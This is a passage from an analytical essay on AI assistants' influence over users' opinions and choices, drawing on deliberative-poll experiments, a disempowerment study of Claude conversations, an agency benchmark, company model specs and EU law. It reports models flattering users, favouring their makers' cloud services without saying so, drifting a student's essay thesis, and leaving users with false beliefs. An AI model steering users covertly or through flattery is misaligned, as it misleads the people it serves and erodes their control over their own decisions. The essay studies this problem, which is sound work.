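We could instead ask how a fair discussion would have affected people's views. In a *deliberative poll*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, organisers survey a random sample of citizens about some proposals and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the proposals in small groups and question competing experts, and then the organisers survey them again. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that an assistant's influence on opinions should resemble that of such a poll. This standard is appealing because people who disagree about where a discussion ought to lead may still agree on a fair way to hold it.

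Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls, held between 2019 and 2023 with 2,460 participants in total. The topics included taxes, voting, energy and how chatbots should behave. They then recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each person a topic and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. About three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, for ten minutes on average. The rest talked to it about travel.

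About 44% of the people who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Hewitt and colleagues calculated the average change for each proposal and compared it with the change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the conversations, both for the questions about American policy (p = .02) and for those about chatbots (p = .01). The group that talked about travel showed no such association. The researchers infer that discussing the topic produced the resemblance, which is plausible, but the travel group was only about a third as large, so its averages were noisier and a real association would have been harder to detect. A direct test of the difference between the two groups would be more convincing.

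Unlike the polls, the conversations did not bring people's opinions closer together. In the polls, the standard deviation of opinions, a measure of how far they spread, fell by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31. After the conversations about American policy, the standard deviation rose by 0.11 and the partisan gap barely changed. The rise was not clearly larger than in the travel group (p = .07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest flattery as a possible cause. A model that agrees with each user may strengthen opinions on both sides, while a stranger in a discussion group might argue back.

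A positive association is also quite easy to achieve. Suppose the polls changed average support for three proposals by +1, 0 and −0.5 points, and a model changed it by +0.9, +0.4 and +0.15. The correlation is perfect, because each of the model's changes is half the poll's plus 0.4. Yet the model increased support for the third proposal, which lost support after people deliberated. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt don't regard a correlation of 1 as the goal. They treat a result of zero or below as a cause for concern, and warn that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments.

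Deliberation is also an imperfect standard. Experts have to decide what goes into the briefing materials, polls go out of date, and a well-informed model might sometimes give a better answer than a weekend of discussion. There are no deliberative polls about databases, and the nearest equivalent would be a panel of experienced developers who hear what a club needs and argue over the options. That would be far too expensive for one photo gallery, but a panel could settle a few dozen typical cases, and auditors could reuse its answers.

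### Effects across many users

Influence that each person accepts can add up to a result few of them would have chosen. If an assistant moves a million posts slightly toward one side, hardly any of the writers has much reason to complain, but public debate may still shift, as average opinion did in the network simulations. If most small clubs store their photos with one company, that company gains power over prices, even if every club chose sensibly.

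The six models in the deliberation experiment influenced people in much the same way. Kroner Dale and colleagues call this encouraging, and it is reassuring for anyone who feared that one company's model would have a peculiar effect. But if the models share a mistake, users can't escape it by switching models, and the errors won't cancel out.

It's hard to say how much combined influence is too much. Textbooks and famous teachers also push large numbers of people in the same direction, and people usually don't object. Asking an assistant to correct the problem in individual conversations could be unfair to the users. The volunteer wants the database that suits her club, and she would be right to object if the assistant recommended a worse one because too many other clubs had PostgreSQL. Model makers and regulators can see the totals, so this standard suits them better than it suits a single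 project.

### The three cases compared

| Standard | Duplicate check | Maker's cloud service | Neutral essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| User left it open | Yes | Yes, probably without realising | No, the draft had a thesis |
| Visible, with reasons | Yes | No | Each edit was visible, the drift less so |
| Endorsed on reflection | Very likely | Depends on cost and alternatives | Uncertain |
| Resembles fair deliberation | Very likely | Only if rivals got a fair comparison | Only if good counterarguments moved him |
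| Tolerable across many users | Yes | Could concentrate the market | Fewer people might defend a position |

The duplicate check is clearly acceptable influence, but only because the assistant mentioned it. Suppose two sisters each pay the same fee from their mother's account on the same day. If the program silently discarded one payment as a duplicate, the club would send a reminder to a member who had paid.

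The cloud service is the clearest failure. One sentence naming the service, its price and a rival would fix most of it. The volunteer has a particular reason to want that sentence, because some models favour their makers' services and the maker gains if she keeps using the service. If she still chose the same service after reading it, there would be little to object to.

The essay is the hardest case to judge. If the student met an argument he couldn't answer, a good discussion should have made him less sure of his thesis. If he only accepted smoother sentences, he gave up his thesis without deciding to. The finished text could be identical in both cases, so a teacher would have to ask him what happened. An assistant could help by showing him the draft's thesis next to the new one and asking which he means.

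Visibility is probably the most useful of the five standards for an assistant to act on. Telling users about a choice takes little effort, and they can't endorse or reject a choice they don't know about. To avoid giving users too many notices, the assistant could mention only choices that cost money, are hard to reverse, benefit its maker or contradict something the user said.

### Is approval in the moment enough?

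If users approved each change as it came, it might seem that nobody else has grounds to object. The best evidence against relying on such approval comes from Anthropic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had models do the reading. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of risk:

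- *Reality distortion*: the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming that colleagues are conspiring against them.
- *Value judgment distortion*: the user hands moral judgments to the assistant, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion*: the user hands over personal decisions or actions that depend on their values, such as what to write to an ex.

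Sharma and colleagues call these forms of disempowerment *potential*, because a transcript seldom reveals what a person really values or what they did next.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. With moderate cases included, at least one kind of risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software development.

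Even infrequent classification errors could change the rarest figures a lot. In a sample of 1.5 million, 0.076% is 1,140 conversations. If Opus wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 3,000 as severe, about 500 of those 1,140 would be mistakes. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one severity level of a human's, but that check can't rule out errors this infrequent.

The team also studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have actually acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude wrote and then told it "it wasn't me". Ratings stayed above average when users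 seemed to have come to believe something false, and most of these users went on believing it.

We therefore can't say that users generally regret such exchanges once they have acted on them. Even for actions, the low ratings partly result from the method, because Opus identified harmful actions largely by the regret users expressed. This would leave out users who followed the advice and were pleased, or who never came back to complain. The result for false beliefs is more troubling for both approval and endorsement as standards, since a misled user may remain satisfied indefinitely.

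Companies also use people's preferences to train models. Sharma and colleagues tested a *preference model*, a program that predicts which answers people will favour, which had been trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote up 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgment, generated up to 32 answers to each, and had the preference model pick among them. The answers it picked took over the user's judgment about as often as randomly chosen ones did, so the preference model did little to encourage or discourage this behaviour.

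The study mainly concerns personal decisions, and it can't show how often assistants steer shared projects badly. Its scale rates help with technical tasks as having no potential for action distortion, so the low figure for software partly follows from the definition. An agent that quietly chose its maker's cloud service would probably count as "none". The study's reason for doubting approval does apply to projects: people often like an answer before they can know its drawbacks.

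### Testing whether assistants support the user's agency

Sturgeon and colleagues define human agency as the capacity to shape one's future through deliberate action, and chose six assistant behaviours that seem to support it. GPT-4.1 wrote 500 simulated user messages for each behaviour. Another OpenAI model, o3, scored the replies by deducting points from a maximum of ten. The table gives the average score for 25 models.

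| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value that the user holds | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
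| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become, say, the user's partner | 33.0% |

No company did well on everything. Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but had the lowest average for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%, compared with 56.2% for Meta's. Newer models weren't always better. The Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24% for social boundaries, down from around 90% for three versions of Claude 3.5. Scores for clarifying questions rose from under 10% for twelve older models to between 62% and 81% for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Those three were the newest models tested and have all since been replaced, so the scores are now a poor guide to choosing an assistant.

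People disagree about what supporting agency looks like. When 468 people rated a sample of 900 replies, o3's ratings agreed moderately with their average (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). A typical person's ratings agreed much less with the average of the other raters (0.32). Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating the scores as a ranking or as a target for developers.

Some of the low scores may reflect good service. In the test of value manipulation, the simulated users held odd values, such as a fondness for palindromes, and had to trade them off against ordinary benefits such as money. An assistant that tried to change their minds would lose points. But if someone wanted to turn down a better-paid job because the other employer's name was a palindrome, most people would want a friend to mention the salary once. Clarifying questions also take time, and a user who has to answer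 five before seeing a draft may wish the assistant had guessed.

The volunteer would have benefited from more interference of this kind. When she agreed to a database, the most helpful reply might have been that a shared spreadsheet would be enough and that her successor could maintain it. That reply would have steered her away from a plan she had just approved. If an assistant never objects, the user stays formally in charge, but the project is worse. A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to raise a serious doubt once, explain it, and then do what the user decides.

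### What the companies promise

OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its public rules for its models, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the rules around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The new text also explains how a model should use earlier conversations and memories to work out what someone wants. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

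Earlier versions of the Model Spec dealt with steering fairly directly. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from 2025, said that models should not steer users with an agenda and should help them make their own best decisions. The version OpenAI (2025) published that October also told models to give users the information they need for informed decisions. In March 2026, the company described a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. This commitment would rule out training a model to sell cloud storage. It less clearly covers an unintended leaning, such as one a model picks up from its maker's documentation, because it concerns what OpenAI is trying to do.

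Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) covers influence in more detail. It asks Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and to be wary of promoting its own views. Claude may voice concerns about a user's plan but should respect decisions that are the user's to make. Influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing is a warning sign, while reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. These tests are close to the visibility and endorsement standards. OpenAI's framework is closer to the open-choice standard because it depends more on ranking instructions and supplying defaults where there are none. Both documents would probably lead to the same answers in the three cases here.

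These describe how the companies want their models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully comply. It also says the Spec covers the model, not the whole product. That leaves a gap, because a product can steer more strongly than its model, as Claude Code seemed to.

### What European law covers

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation.

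"Would not otherwise have made" is the same comparison that defines steering, so anyone complaining about a single project would have to show what the person would have done without the assistant. A complaint about the volunteer's photo gallery would probably fail simply because a small monthly bill is hardly significant harm. A complaint about the essay would also fail, unless somebody had deliberately built the assistant to mislead.

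Tsirtsis and colleagues don't discuss Article 5, but they argue that the rest of the Act also doesn't cover the small biases they measured in edited posts. Companies that provide general-purpose models must document how they test them, but it is unclear whether they must test if the models tend to push texts in one direction. Makers of the largest models, trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also assess systemic risks, but a slight slant in edited posts is unlikely to count as one. The Act treats systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, but a button for improving posts isn't intended to do that.

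Disclosure rules help only a little. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Tsirtsis and colleagues think this requirement will seldom apply to the platforms. A general label might not achieve much anyway, judging by the British chatbot experiment.

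A second law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections, civic debate and fundamental rights. This law looks more likely to apply, but the edited posts needn't be false or illegal, and Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would treat the bias as a systemic risk without better evidence of its effects. If researchers showed that such edits change how people vote, parts of both laws might apply. In the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, Tsirtsis's co-author Sandra Wachter describes AI editing as a subtle form of influence that "the law has yet to catch up with".

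Banning such biases would be difficult, because almost every edit changes a text a little and there is no agreed definition of a neutral edit. A more practical rule would require large platforms to score a sample of posts before and after editing and publish the average shift for each topic. Outside researchers have already done this with old tweets, and a platform could do it with the posts its users publish.
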